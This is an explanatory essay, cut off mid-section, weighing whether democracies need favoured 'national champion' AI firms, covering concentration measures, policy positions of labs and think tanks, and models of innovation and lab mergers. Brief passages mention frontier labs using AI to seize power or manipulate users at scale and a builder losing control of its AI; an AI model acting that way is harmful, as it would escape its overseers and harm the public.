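# Whether democracies need a few national champion firms to win the AI race

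## What a national champion is and what the argument claims

In mid-November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies "national champions" in artificial intelligence, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026), the aim was to help them win business abroad against Chinese rivals.

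A national champion is a domestic firm that a government favours to help it beat foreign rivals. Governments can do this in many ways, such as giving state aid, encouraging domestic mergers and opposing foreign takeovers (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions*, 2009). In 1967 the British government bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies and merged them into the British Steel Corporation. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969 and gave it subsidies and preference in public purchasing. In 2018 China designated Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek, Tencent and SenseTime as AI champions.

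A firm that outgrew its rivals without government help is not a champion in this sense, however large it is. The distinction is less clear when a large firm asks the government not to enforce a law against it, because not enforcing a law can also be a favour.

The candidates for national champion in AI do different jobs. A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the best existing level. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Adam Segal counts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Frontier labs need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes from many specialised chips working together. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google is therefore both a frontier lab and a hyperscaler.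 Nvidia designs the chips that most of the others depend on.

Industrial policy is government action that favours particular industries or firms. Some economists use the term more widely. The OECD's *Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) applies it to any intervention meant to improve the structural performance of domestic business. It separates "horizontal" measures, which are open to every firm, from "targeted" ones, which are open only to some. Support for champions is targeted by definition, but a horizontal measure can have a similar effect. For example, a tax credit for building data centres, even if open to all, would go mostly to the few companies that build them on a vast scale.

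Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, limits monopolies, mergers and agreements among competitors. A government can subsidise an industry and still enforce antitrust law strictly within it.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is how far a few firms hold most of a market or resource. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

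HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five firms with 20% of the market each give an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. Two firms with 50% each give 2 × 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so one firm with 60% and four with 10% each give 4,000, twice as much as five equal firms. If two firms with shares a and b merge and keep all their customers, the index rises by 2ab. A merger between two of the five equal firms would raise the index from 2,000 to 2,800.

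The HHI depends on how the market is defined, which matters a good deal for champions. If two American firms split the American market equally, and they and three foreign firms hold 20% each of the world market, the HHI is 5,000 in the United States and 2,000 worldwide. Both figures are correct, so a supporter of the two firms can point to stiff foreign competition, while a critic can point out that American customers have only two suppliers. The index also doesn't measure political influence or a government's ability to make a firm obey the law.

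### The four premises

*US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical history by the research group AI Now Institute, documents how executives, lobbyists and officials have pressed versions of the case for American champions since at least 2018. The full argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever leads in AI gains decisive power over others.
2. Only a few firms can reach the scale that leading requires.
3. State support and lenient antitrust enlarge those firms' lead over foreign rivals.
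4. The concentration this creates at home is less dangerous than losing, or democratic institutions can keep it in check.

Whether a lead brings decisive power depends on how long it lasts and what its holder can do with it. Segal writes that many leaders of frontier labs expect scaling laws to hold, meaning that model performance will keep improving at predictable rates with model size, data and compute. If so, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field, could arrive within three to five years. Segal adds that superintelligence is not a given, but that the gap between leaders and followers could widen further if advanced models can speed up AI development. A lead of a few months might then become permanent. If followers can instead reproduce each advance within a few months, the lead is closer to an ordinary commercial advantage. The relevant evidence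 is therefore the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models over time, the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, and cases in which better models gave a country military or economic leverage.

Testing the claim about scale requires industry data on what it costs to train a leading model, who owns the chips, and how often a smaller firm catches up with fewer resources. National totals are easy to misread. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of the chips that train and run AI models) as of May 2025, and China had about 15%, but the American lead would be just as large if thirty companies shared the hardware instead of three. Segal also reports more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in the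 2025 fiscal year. Those sums support the view that leading is expensive, but they also suggest that private investors were already paying for it, which makes it harder to argue that the firms would have stayed too small without the state.

OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) attributes to subsidies about 22% of the global market share that expanding firms gained over the past two decades, and 60% for Chinese firms. Between 2005 and 2024, Chinese firms received on average three to eight times the subsidies of their competitors in OECD economies. Supporters of national champions can fairly conclude that subsidies shift market share and that China, the main rival, uses them heavily. But the figures cover industrial sectors, not AI, and they concern sales, which a firm can win through low prices without leading in technology.

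They also have no bearing on lenient antitrust, the other half of the premise, about which specialists are more doubtful. In CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Industrial Policy* (2025), a collection of articles, Bokkerink warns that industrial policy cannot succeed without healthy competition. David S. Evans accepts that market failures justify some interventions but wants competition authorities to remain independent "cops on the beat". The Biden administration took a similar position in its 2021 executive order on competition. According to the AI Now Institute, the order's answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition at home and abroad. The opposing argument is that breaking up American firms would weaken them while their Chinese rivals stay whole. China's own conduct complicates this argument, since Beijing has tightened antitrust enforcement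 against Alibaba and Tencent, though some observers see this as a way of bringing the companies into line with state plans. Settling the matter would require cases in which governments enforced antitrust against a technological leader, or chose not to, and a record of what happened to innovation afterwards.

The premise about concentration at home is that it is the lesser danger, or at least that institutions can check it. The first claim requires weighing two harms that have mostly not happened yet, and a good part of that weighing is a value judgement. The second can be tested against more definite evidence: what companies spend on lobbying, whether laws pass over their objections, whether courts and agencies can restrain them, and whether the companies can resist a government that abuses its power over them. Segal holds that no productive and predictable balance between AI firms and the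 American state currently exists. Lenient antitrust makes the problem worse, because antitrust is one of the checks.

The argument's premise is also in tension with its conclusion. The more power a leading AI system confers, the more power its controllers have, and under a champions policy those would be a few companies, the government that backs them, or both. Segal writes that frontier labs with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or develop new weapons to seize power. Anyone who regards AI as decisive has to take seriously both the danger of losing the race and the danger of concentrated power, while someone who regards it as an ordinary industry has little reason to fear either. The argument is strongest if AI gives a country great power over other countries but gives those who build it only modest power over their fellow citizens, and that combination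 needs its own defence.

The conclusion requires all four premises. Suppose a reader gives the first an 80% chance of being true, and each of the others an 80% chance if those before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A policy may still be justified at 41%, or at a far lower probability, if losing the race would be catastrophic. But that calculation must also weigh unlikely catastrophes at home in the same way.

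### Three versions of the claim

People who say that democracies need champions may be recommending quite different policies. The most modest is not to break up large firms. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a press photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A stronger version is selective support, in which the government picks firms and helps them by funding them, buying from them, promoting their exports or becoming a part owner. The most far-reaching is to merge separate efforts into one state-backed project.

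The policies would affect concentration very differently. In the earlier example of five equal labs, the HHI is 2,000. Restraint would leave it there, at least at first. If selective support let two of the labs grow to 30% each while the other three shrank equally, the HHI would rise to about 2,330. A single project would raise it to 10,000.

Leaving a large firm intact and giving it selective support also need different justifications. Solid proof that splitting Google's AI research from its data centres would slow the research would be a good reason not to split them, but it wouldn't justify a subsidy. Google might not need the money, or might spend it on things it would have bought anyway. The case for selective support has to show that the help produces something that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that officials can choose the right firms.

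Even if selective support works, and subsidised labs improve their models faster than the others, that would not show that the government should merge them. The labs may improve quickly because they are racing one another, and a merger would end that race. Several labs can also try several approaches, so that a mistake at one of them does not become the mistake of the whole country. A supporter of the single project can reply that separate labs waste scarce chips on duplicate work, and that one project is easier to secure against theft. Those are serious points, but a successful subsidy would not be evidence for either.

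In their background note for the 2009 OECD meeting, David Spector, Antoine Chapsal and Laurent Eymard broke the case for creating champions by merger into four assumptions: larger firms are more efficient; markets on their own fail to produce large enough firms; firms have too little incentive to merge, or merger law stops them; and governments can identify the right champions. They found the support for each weak, and concluded that such policies should be the exception and that the burden of proof lies with the government proposing them.

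Spector and colleagues also thought the case for protecting existing champions was weak, but for a different reason. They argued that many innovations come from new entrants, and that much productivity growth comes from business moving to better firms, which protection slows. This objection applies to restraint and selective support in AI to the extent that those policies keep newcomers out. How far they do so is an open question, since leaving Google intact would not shield it from every challenger. A long list of botched state mergers would be a reason for caution about a single AI project, but not a reason to break up a company that grew by itself.

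### What winning means

"Winning the AI race" can mean having the best model, the widest adoption at home, or the largest share of foreign markets. A country can do well on one and badly on another.

Most people picture winning the AI race as having the best model, and the argument about decisive power fits this meaning most naturally. Segal reports forty notable models for the United States in 2024, fifteen for China and three for Europe, but such crude counts are a poor guide to which model is strongest, or by how much. If scale alone determines which model is best, concentrating compute in a few firms could plausibly help.

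Adoption at home is how thoroughly businesses, schools, hospitals and government agencies use AI. Several governments that cannot hope to train the leading models, including those of India, Japan and South Korea, are betting that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Adoption depends heavily on low prices and a choice of suppliers, which is an argument for competition. A country with the best models in the world could still use AI less than its rival if its two champions charged high prices.

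Foreign market share is the most openly stated goal of current American policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for international trade, as saying that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. Department material from the next month quotes him on basing the world's next AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". The reported list of champions is part of this effort. Two days after the *Journal* story, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire Cailianshe (财联社), carried a Commerce Department statement that the department had selected a first 33 export packages, which are bundles of American AI products that groups of companies put together for foreign buyers.

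These goals can conflict. Selling the strongest chips and models abroad gains customers but may help a rival catch up, so a government that withholds them to protect its technical lead gives up sales. Foreign buyers also care about price and may find a cheaper Chinese model good enough. Stan cites Chinese state media reports that Beijing cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax in October 2026 to take their models overseas. Buyers may also worry about depending on a company that answers to another country's government. Segal, who favours strong relations between Washington and the labs, warns that politicising those relations could lead international partners to mistrust American AI and could slow its uptake abroad.

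## What AI companies, officials and critics have said

Exports are a fairly recent theme in the case for champions. In earlier years, technology executives often brought up China to fend off break-ups, as in Zuckerberg's 2018 hearing notes. He and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, also argued in public that if the United States broke up its large technology companies, large Chinese ones would dominate the world. Zuckerberg objected that the Chinese companies "do not share the values that we have", as quoted in Sitaraman's *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020). Eric Schmidt, former head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also answered calls for break-ups by pointing to competition with China. Even Congressman Ro Khanna and Senator Mark Warner, both critics of the large companies, named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as potential global powers.

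Zuckerberg made only part of the argument, namely that lenient antitrust protects American firms against Chinese ones. He was defending a social network, and his point does not depend on whether AI brings decisive power.

Sitaraman, a legal scholar, replied that the companies were less interested in competing with China than in doing business there. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing and proposed a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. Microsoft had built an edition of Windows for the Chinese government. Facebook was absent from China only because officials there kept blocking it. Sitaraman argued that Beijing gains leverage over the United States when a few large American companies depend on sales in China. He thought that if the market had many smaller companies, some would stay out of China.

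He took seriously the opposite possibility, that a monopolist can afford to give up the Chinese market while a small firm with thin margins cannot. He answered that the large companies of 2020 were not giving it up. Anthropic fits that pattern poorly, since it now wants Washington to cut Chinese labs off from American chips and models. Chip sellers fit it better. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) reports that the second Trump administration began to loosen chip controls on China after heavy industry lobbying. A company's size alone does not show whether it will be willing to give up the Chinese market.

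### Whether leading takes large firms

*America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, by the head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that America has too much debt to match China's subsidies. Companies must therefore pay for the research themselves, it says, and only very large ones earn enough to do so. By ITIF's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together invested more in research and development in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. The paper describes many start-ups, by contrast, as "sitting ducks" for Chinese competitors. ITIF recommends restraint in antitrust partly because it thinks large subsidies are unaffordable, which sets it apart from those who want the government to fund champions.

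The research figures show that the five companies spend heavily, but not that the same businesses would spend less after a split. If Amazon's retail and cloud businesses became separate companies, each would keep its revenue and could keep its researchers. Research would suffer if one business's profits had been funding the other's experiments, or if the two had been sharing staff and data that neither could replace. ITIF measures neither effect. It relies instead on history, blaming antitrust action for the losses of RCA, AT&T and IBM to foreign rivals.

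Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, drew the opposite lesson from history. She argued that "lumbering monopolies" cannot deliver the breakthroughs that start-ups produce, and that America should choose "competition over national champions". Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) quotes her in support of the same conclusion. The article responded to a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that nearly matched the latest American reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. Beijing had given its chosen champions cash and favourable policies, yet DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund. Brookings added that the American breakthroughs also came from start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, but management held it back, possibly because it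 threatened the search business.

The think tank ITIF replied in *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* that the start-ups had built on the giants' work. In 2017 Google researchers created the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and several of them later co-founded or joined OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon pioneered the cloud computing that lets a start-up train a large model without owning a data centre. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and within a month Google struck a similar deal with Anthropic.

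These accounts are compatible. Google could invent the transformer and still be slow to sell a product based on it, while OpenAI could move quickly with Microsoft's money. Neither account settles whether the start-ups needed partners as large and varied as Google and Microsoft are now, since a stand-alone cloud company could also rent out chips and buy shares in a lab. DeepSeek's success counts against the idea that officials can pick the right champions, because the firms Beijing favoured did not make the advance. It is much weaker evidence on whether breaking up Google would help America, and ITIF accepts that the episode neither vindicates nor discredits antitrust.

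ITIF has also defended large firms by arguing that AI is already competitive. *Antitrust and AI*, its summary of testimony to a House subcommittee, points to new entrants in models, cloud computing and chips, and concludes that aggressive enforcement would be premature. At the same hearing Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, warned that a cloud provider with a stake in one AI start-up may have reason to limit other start-ups' access to its computers. ITIF's testimony is hard to reconcile with its remark about sitting ducks. If newcomers such as Anthropic can lead, a firm does not need to be a giant to lead. ITIF's answer is that the newcomers thrive because giants invest in them, but that makes Bedoya's worry more important, because the giants then decide which newcomers get the computers.

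The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took a more moderate line in July 2025. It argued that large scale is "frequently necessary", because AI demands huge amounts of data, compute and energy, and the top technology firms had committed $320 billion to AI for that year. It still wanted enforcers to punish particular violations of antitrust law, but said they should stop treating size as an offence. The institute was criticising a Republican administration whose antitrust officials had kept much of Khan's suspicion of large companies. One of them, the FTC commissioner Mark Meador, had written that "Big is bad".

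R Street and Brookings disagree most sharply about acquisitions. R Street sees the chance of a sale to a large company as a reason for investors to fund a start-up. Brookings thinks this model no longer works, because the sale pays investors by removing a competitor. It would rather make it easier for start-ups to list their shares. The main question is how many start-ups would go unfunded if large companies could not buy them, and neither side offers an estimate.

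### The argument for a lead

The heads of the frontier labs put more weight on the danger of losing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, that either the United States and its allies will spread the benefits of AI and open up access to it, or authoritarian governments and movements will use it to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. The day before, he had complained in an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) that governments were not taking the matter seriously enough.

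In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed what he called the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same terms than by competing. Even a temporary advantage might be enough to start this process.

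Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* explains the premise about decisive power more fully. He shares the concern that a lead could widen as AI speeds up its own development, and argues that a country with far better AI could outwit everyone else in weapons design, cyberattack and propaganda. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a country, he writes, because its AI might find ways to detect submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He is not certain of this, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

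Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) develops these ideas through two scenarios. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. The paper adds political stability during the economic transition as a fourth meaning of winning. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line. Still, it treats having the best models as the most important goal, and expects a lead by 2028 to be "enormously advantageous".

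Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding's best objection is that technologies with many uses spread slowly, as he found when he studied more than ten of them, including electricity. Electrification took decades to transform armies, and mattered most in communication, transport and logistics. If AI needs ten years to affect national power, a lead of a year or two in models is worth less. Chip controls also look worse over that period, because they give China a reason to build its own supply and it would have time to do so.

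The evidence on how quickly AI makes a difference probably varies by use. In one case from Anthropic's paper, a model made a large difference almost at once. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A bug-finding model needs little more than the code, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electricity. Ding's argument is stronger for logistics than for cyberattack. He is less persuasive when he mocks Amodei for moving his date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, because a slip of a year or two is small for such a forecast. He replies to the suggestion that AI could speed up its own development mainly with the example of three OpenAI engineers who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

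Ding also rejects the choice between two worlds, and his objection applies equally to Altman. China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the globe, and the two countries' industries are already entangled. For example, Perplexity, an American start-up, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Amodei has answered similar objections by arguing that a balance of power would not be good enough, since each bloc could still use AI to crush dissent among its own people. That concern is serious, but addressing it would require the entente to use its lead to change how other governments behave, and a lead big enough to deter an attack may not be enough for that.

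Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His disagreement with the strategy's supporters depends partly on whether the winner could control the AI it built. If it could not, winning the race would be worth little to anyone, including a democracy.

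### What the labs ask for

None of these texts proposes that the government merge American labs or relax antitrust law for them. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Issues Call To Arms* (2024) lists four parts of Altman's programme: better security, more AI infrastructure, a commercial diplomacy policy, and global norms for developing and using AI. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, the Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for safety legislation, also credits him with calling for clear export controls. Anthropic wants the government to close gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation (here, secretly collecting an American model's answers to train a rival), and promote exports of American AI.

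One can call for an American lead in AI without calling for the labs to merge. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and tighter chip controls set the Chinese labs back by a year. The lead grows to eighteen months, in the middle of Anthropic's target range, whether the United States has five frontier labs or one. Merging the five would lengthen the lead only if the merged lab produced a better model than the competing labs would have, or produced one sooner. The texts on chip controls give no evidence that it would.

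The labs' requests could still increase concentration. If three American and two Chinese labs each held a fifth of the world market, the HHI would be 2,000. If the controls then drove out the Chinese labs and the Americans divided their customers equally, the index would rise to about 3,333 without a merger. Similarly, in Anthropic's better scenario, "a small number of AI labs" lead, all of them American, and Chinese firms compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic presents the small number as a forecast rather than a request, but customers who now use cheap Chinese models would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

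Some of the requests come closer to a champions policy than chip controls do. Anthropic endorses the administration's efforts to promote exports, which are selective support if officials choose whose products to promote. Infrastructure may help any company or only a few, depending on who gets the permits and electricity. Anthropic also wants the government to make it easier for American labs to share information about distillation attacks. The labs may need clarity under antitrust law to do so, but sharing warnings about an attacker is very different from setting prices together or pooling research.

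### A bargain between industry and the state

Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on AI in Biden's White House, propose a closer relationship between the government and AI companies. They accept that private money has paid for AI's growth but argue that the industry now needs things only the government can provide or facilitate. One is energy, and they cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They also want the government to admit more foreign talent, since 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and to help companies defend their models against foreign spies. In return, companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI and work with officials on safety testing.

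Most of this state support would be open to any AI company. Buchanan and Collins want companies, not citizens, to pay for the new power supply. They do not propose to merge labs or shield them from antitrust, and they expect some companies that now look unstoppable to fall behind newcomers. Their model is the nineteenth-century American railways, which private companies mostly planned and built under government permits and safety rules. That model is uncomfortable for anyone worried about concentration, because the railways' power over farmers and other shippers led Congress to regulate them in 1887.

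Susannah Glickman, who teaches at Stony Brook University, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, object to support on the industry's terms. They argue that in an arms race any restraint on corporate power comes to look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo programme, and that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive. They criticise "unconditional" support, and Buchanan and Collins do attach conditions. Companies that do national security work would have to meet strict security standards, but the safety testing is voluntary. A company could take the faster permits and later withdraw from the testing with no obvious penalty.

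A state-backed national project need not rely on a single lab either. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, by a recent political science student, calls for a national consortium on artificial general intelligence with matched public and private funding. The consortium would coordinate energy and computing and pay for shared research, but could not build commercial products or pick winners among its members. The author concedes that firms may try to turn the programme to their own benefit, and proposes independent audits and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue it.

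The table records how far each of the main supporting texts goes.

| Text | Does a lead bring decisive power? | Does leading take very large firms? | What should the government do? | Concentrated power at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, *America Needs Big Tech* | Technological leadership is at stake | Yes | Refrain from break-ups | Denies that there is a monopoly crisis |
| R Street Institute | AI matters for security and values | Frequently | Limit antitrust to specific violations | Accepts some scrutiny |
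| Altman | Yes | Not claimed | Security, infrastructure, diplomacy, norms | Not discussed |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Yes | Not claimed | Build a coalition and deny rivals chips | Hopes that AI will favour democracy |
| Anthropic | Yes | Expects few leading labs | Chip controls, action on distillation, exports | Says little |
| Buchanan and Collins | Vital for security and the economy | No, expects newcomers | Energy, visas and security help | Names it as a risk |
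| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Yes | Not claimed | Deny China chips, limit abuses at home | Treats it as a grave danger |

### AI companies as a danger in their own right

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranks those he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include the companies, as he runs one. AI companies control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use those models, and some reach hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and machinery, but could, for example, use their products to manipulate users on a massive scale.

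His ranking supports the premise that losing to China is worse than concentration at home, but only with heavy qualifications. He compares the AI tools of democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. A government ordinarily needs many people's cooperation to repress its citizens, and AI could remove that safeguard by doing those people's jobs. He therefore wants firm bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and close oversight of autonomous weapons. He considers ties between AI companies and the government necessary, but says they "must have limits and boundaries". He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control companies this powerful, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let single individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability.

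The ranking is a personal judgement without probabilities attached, and the greatest danger is not necessarily the one policy should address first. American voters and courts have far more influence over American companies than over Beijing, so effort spent on the smaller danger from those companies might do more good. A policy that reduces the risk from China by strengthening American companies and agencies also increases two of the other risks on the list. Amodei recognises this when he writes that tools for fighting autocracy could create tyranny at home if democracies take them too far.

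Amodei also worries about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2 percent of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion. If AI companies and their suppliers came to earn $3 trillion a year, personal fortunes could run well into the trillions. Amodei fears that a small group could then control government policy, and that ordinary citizens could lose their leverage once the economy no longer needed their work. He already sees signs of the problem in technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's hostility to AI regulation. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that this concentration of power came about "almost overnight, almost by accident". His remedies are progressive taxation, philanthropy, and companies that argue about policy without taking political sides. He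 does not include antitrust, a striking omission because it is the body of law that deals most directly with the size of companies.

Critics often add that executives talk about China out of self-interest. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) describes Altman's agenda as largely a request for government money, and Ding, in ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of invoking an emergency "for its own purposes". Sitaraman finds it "perfectly understandable" that companies use security arguments to avoid regulation. Anthropic does benefit from chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, but a company's motives don't determine whether the controls work, or whether splitting Google would slow its research. They are a good reason to seek outside confirmation of claims that mainly the companies can check, such as how much Chinese labs gain from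 distillation. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, like Amodei's warning about AI companies, deserve more weight. Writers outside the labs also have ties to AI companies. Buchanan advises Anthropic, and Brookings takes donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft, though it published an argument against making such companies more powerful.

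## What economic and race models predict

How far ahead American firms can get depends partly on how fast they innovate, and economists have long disagreed about whether market power speeds up innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with market power produce much of technical progress. They can pay for research out of their profits and survive a failed project. They can also expect to keep the reward, whereas a firm with many equal rivals risks them copying its invention before it recovers the cost. Schumpeter accepted the resulting monopolies because he expected newer products to destroy them in time.

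In Schumpeter's account, size gives a firm the money for research, and market power gives it a reason to spend that money. Frontier labs already raise vast sums from investors, so they need monopoly profits less than the firms he had in mind. Recovering the money they spend is a more serious problem. If a Chinese lab can match an expensive American model within months and sell it for less, the American lab may never earn back what it spent. Merging the American labs would do little about this, because the competing lab is in China.

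Kenneth Arrow reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 1962 essay on invention, that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns $60 billion a year from its present product, and a better product would earn $100 billion. The monopolist gains only $40 billion a year by inventing it, because the new product replaces its old one. A newcomer with no sales gains the full $100 billion. If the research costs the equivalent of $70 billion a year, the newcomer will pay for it and the monopolist won't. Economists call this the replacement effect. It would explain why Google held back a chatbot that might have hurt its search business, as Brookings suggested.

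Arrow's monopolist faces no risk that someone else will make the invention. If a newcomer's product would wipe out the monopolist's $60 billion, the monopolist has to choose between $100 billion and nothing, so it has as much reason to invest as the newcomer. An American champion would face Chinese rivals, so it would have more reason to invest than Arrow's monopolist. It might have as little reason as Arrow's monopolist in markets that the government closed to foreign firms, such as sales to the government itself.

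In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined the two effects in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*. They compared British industries between 1973 and 1994, using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at either extreme.

The rising side of this curve comes from firms that are level with each other. When competition is weak, level firms all make comfortable profits, and none gains much by pulling ahead. Stronger competition cuts the profits of staying level, so each firm has more reason to innovate to pull ahead. The falling side comes from laggards, which innovate to catch up. If competition between level firms is fierce, catching up earns a laggard little, so it may not try. Fierce competition also makes laggards more common, because level firms work hard to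 pull ahead and those left behind are slow to catch up.

The argument that having fewer American labs would speed up innovation assumes that AI is on the falling side of the curve, where more competition reduces innovation. That is plausible for labs well behind the leaders, which might give up, but less so for the leading labs if they are close enough to overtake one another, because competition spurs evenly matched firms to innovate. The curve also doesn't show the best number of labs, because Aghion and his co-authors measured competition by profit margins rather than by the number of firms.

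### What pooling would gain

The argument for merging labs does not rest only on incentives. A merged lab would also have more chips. How good a model can be depends roughly on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If five equal labs merge, the new lab has five times the compute of any one of them. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which is close to one recent estimate. The merged lab then starts with an advantage worth

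ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.9 years

of algorithmic progress. That is nearly the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

Now suppose the merged lab improves its algorithms more slowly, because no domestic rival is pressing it and fewer teams are trying different ideas. If its efficiency grows only fourfold a year, then after *t* years it has 5 × 4ᵗ units of effective compute, against 6ᵗ for a lab that stayed separate. The two are level when 1.5ᵗ = 5, which gives

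t = ln 5 / ln 1.5 ≈ 4.0 years.

After that, the separate labs would be ahead, and their lead would keep growing. Someone could accept this trade if they expect the race to end within three years, but should not if they expect it to last decades.

The calculation assumes that chips accumulate at the same rate in both cases, that the merged lab can use all its compute together, and that separate labs learn nothing from one another. The table shows the results for different numbers.

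| Case | Yearly efficiency growth, separate labs | Yearly efficiency growth, merged lab | Initial gain from merging | Separate labs catch up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs merge | 6× | 4× | 0.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Rivalry matters less | 6× | 5× | 0.9 years | 8.8 years |
| Rivalry matters more | 6× | 3× | 0.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Merged lab can use only half its compute together | 6× | 4× | 0.5 years | 2.3 years |
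| Three labs merge | 6× | 4× | 0.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Algorithms improve more slowly everywhere | 3× | 2× | 1.5 years | 4.0 years |

The fourth case matters because labs use much of their compute to serve customers, so a merged lab that kept those customers could not put all of its chips into one training run.

Assuming that compute has no effect on how fast algorithms improve favours the separate labs. The assumption is probably false, because labs need compute to test ideas. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of competing labs in which quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. If the same rule held for algorithms, five times the compute would multiply the pace by √5, or about 2.2. A fall from sixfold to fourfold yearly growth is a slowdown of only 23% on a logarithmic scale. The merged lab would therefore still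 improve about 1.7 times as fast as a separate one, and the separate labs would never catch up.

But separate labs read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. If they learn most of what their rivals learn, they already have much of the benefit of pooled research and keep the benefit of rivalry. So the speed argument for merging depends heavily on how many experiments the labs now duplicate, and also on what China does. If the American merger prompted three equal Chinese labs to merge as well, they would gain 0.6 years by the same arithmetic, and the American lead would grow by just over three months.

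### Racing to the precipice

Speed may also make an accident more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

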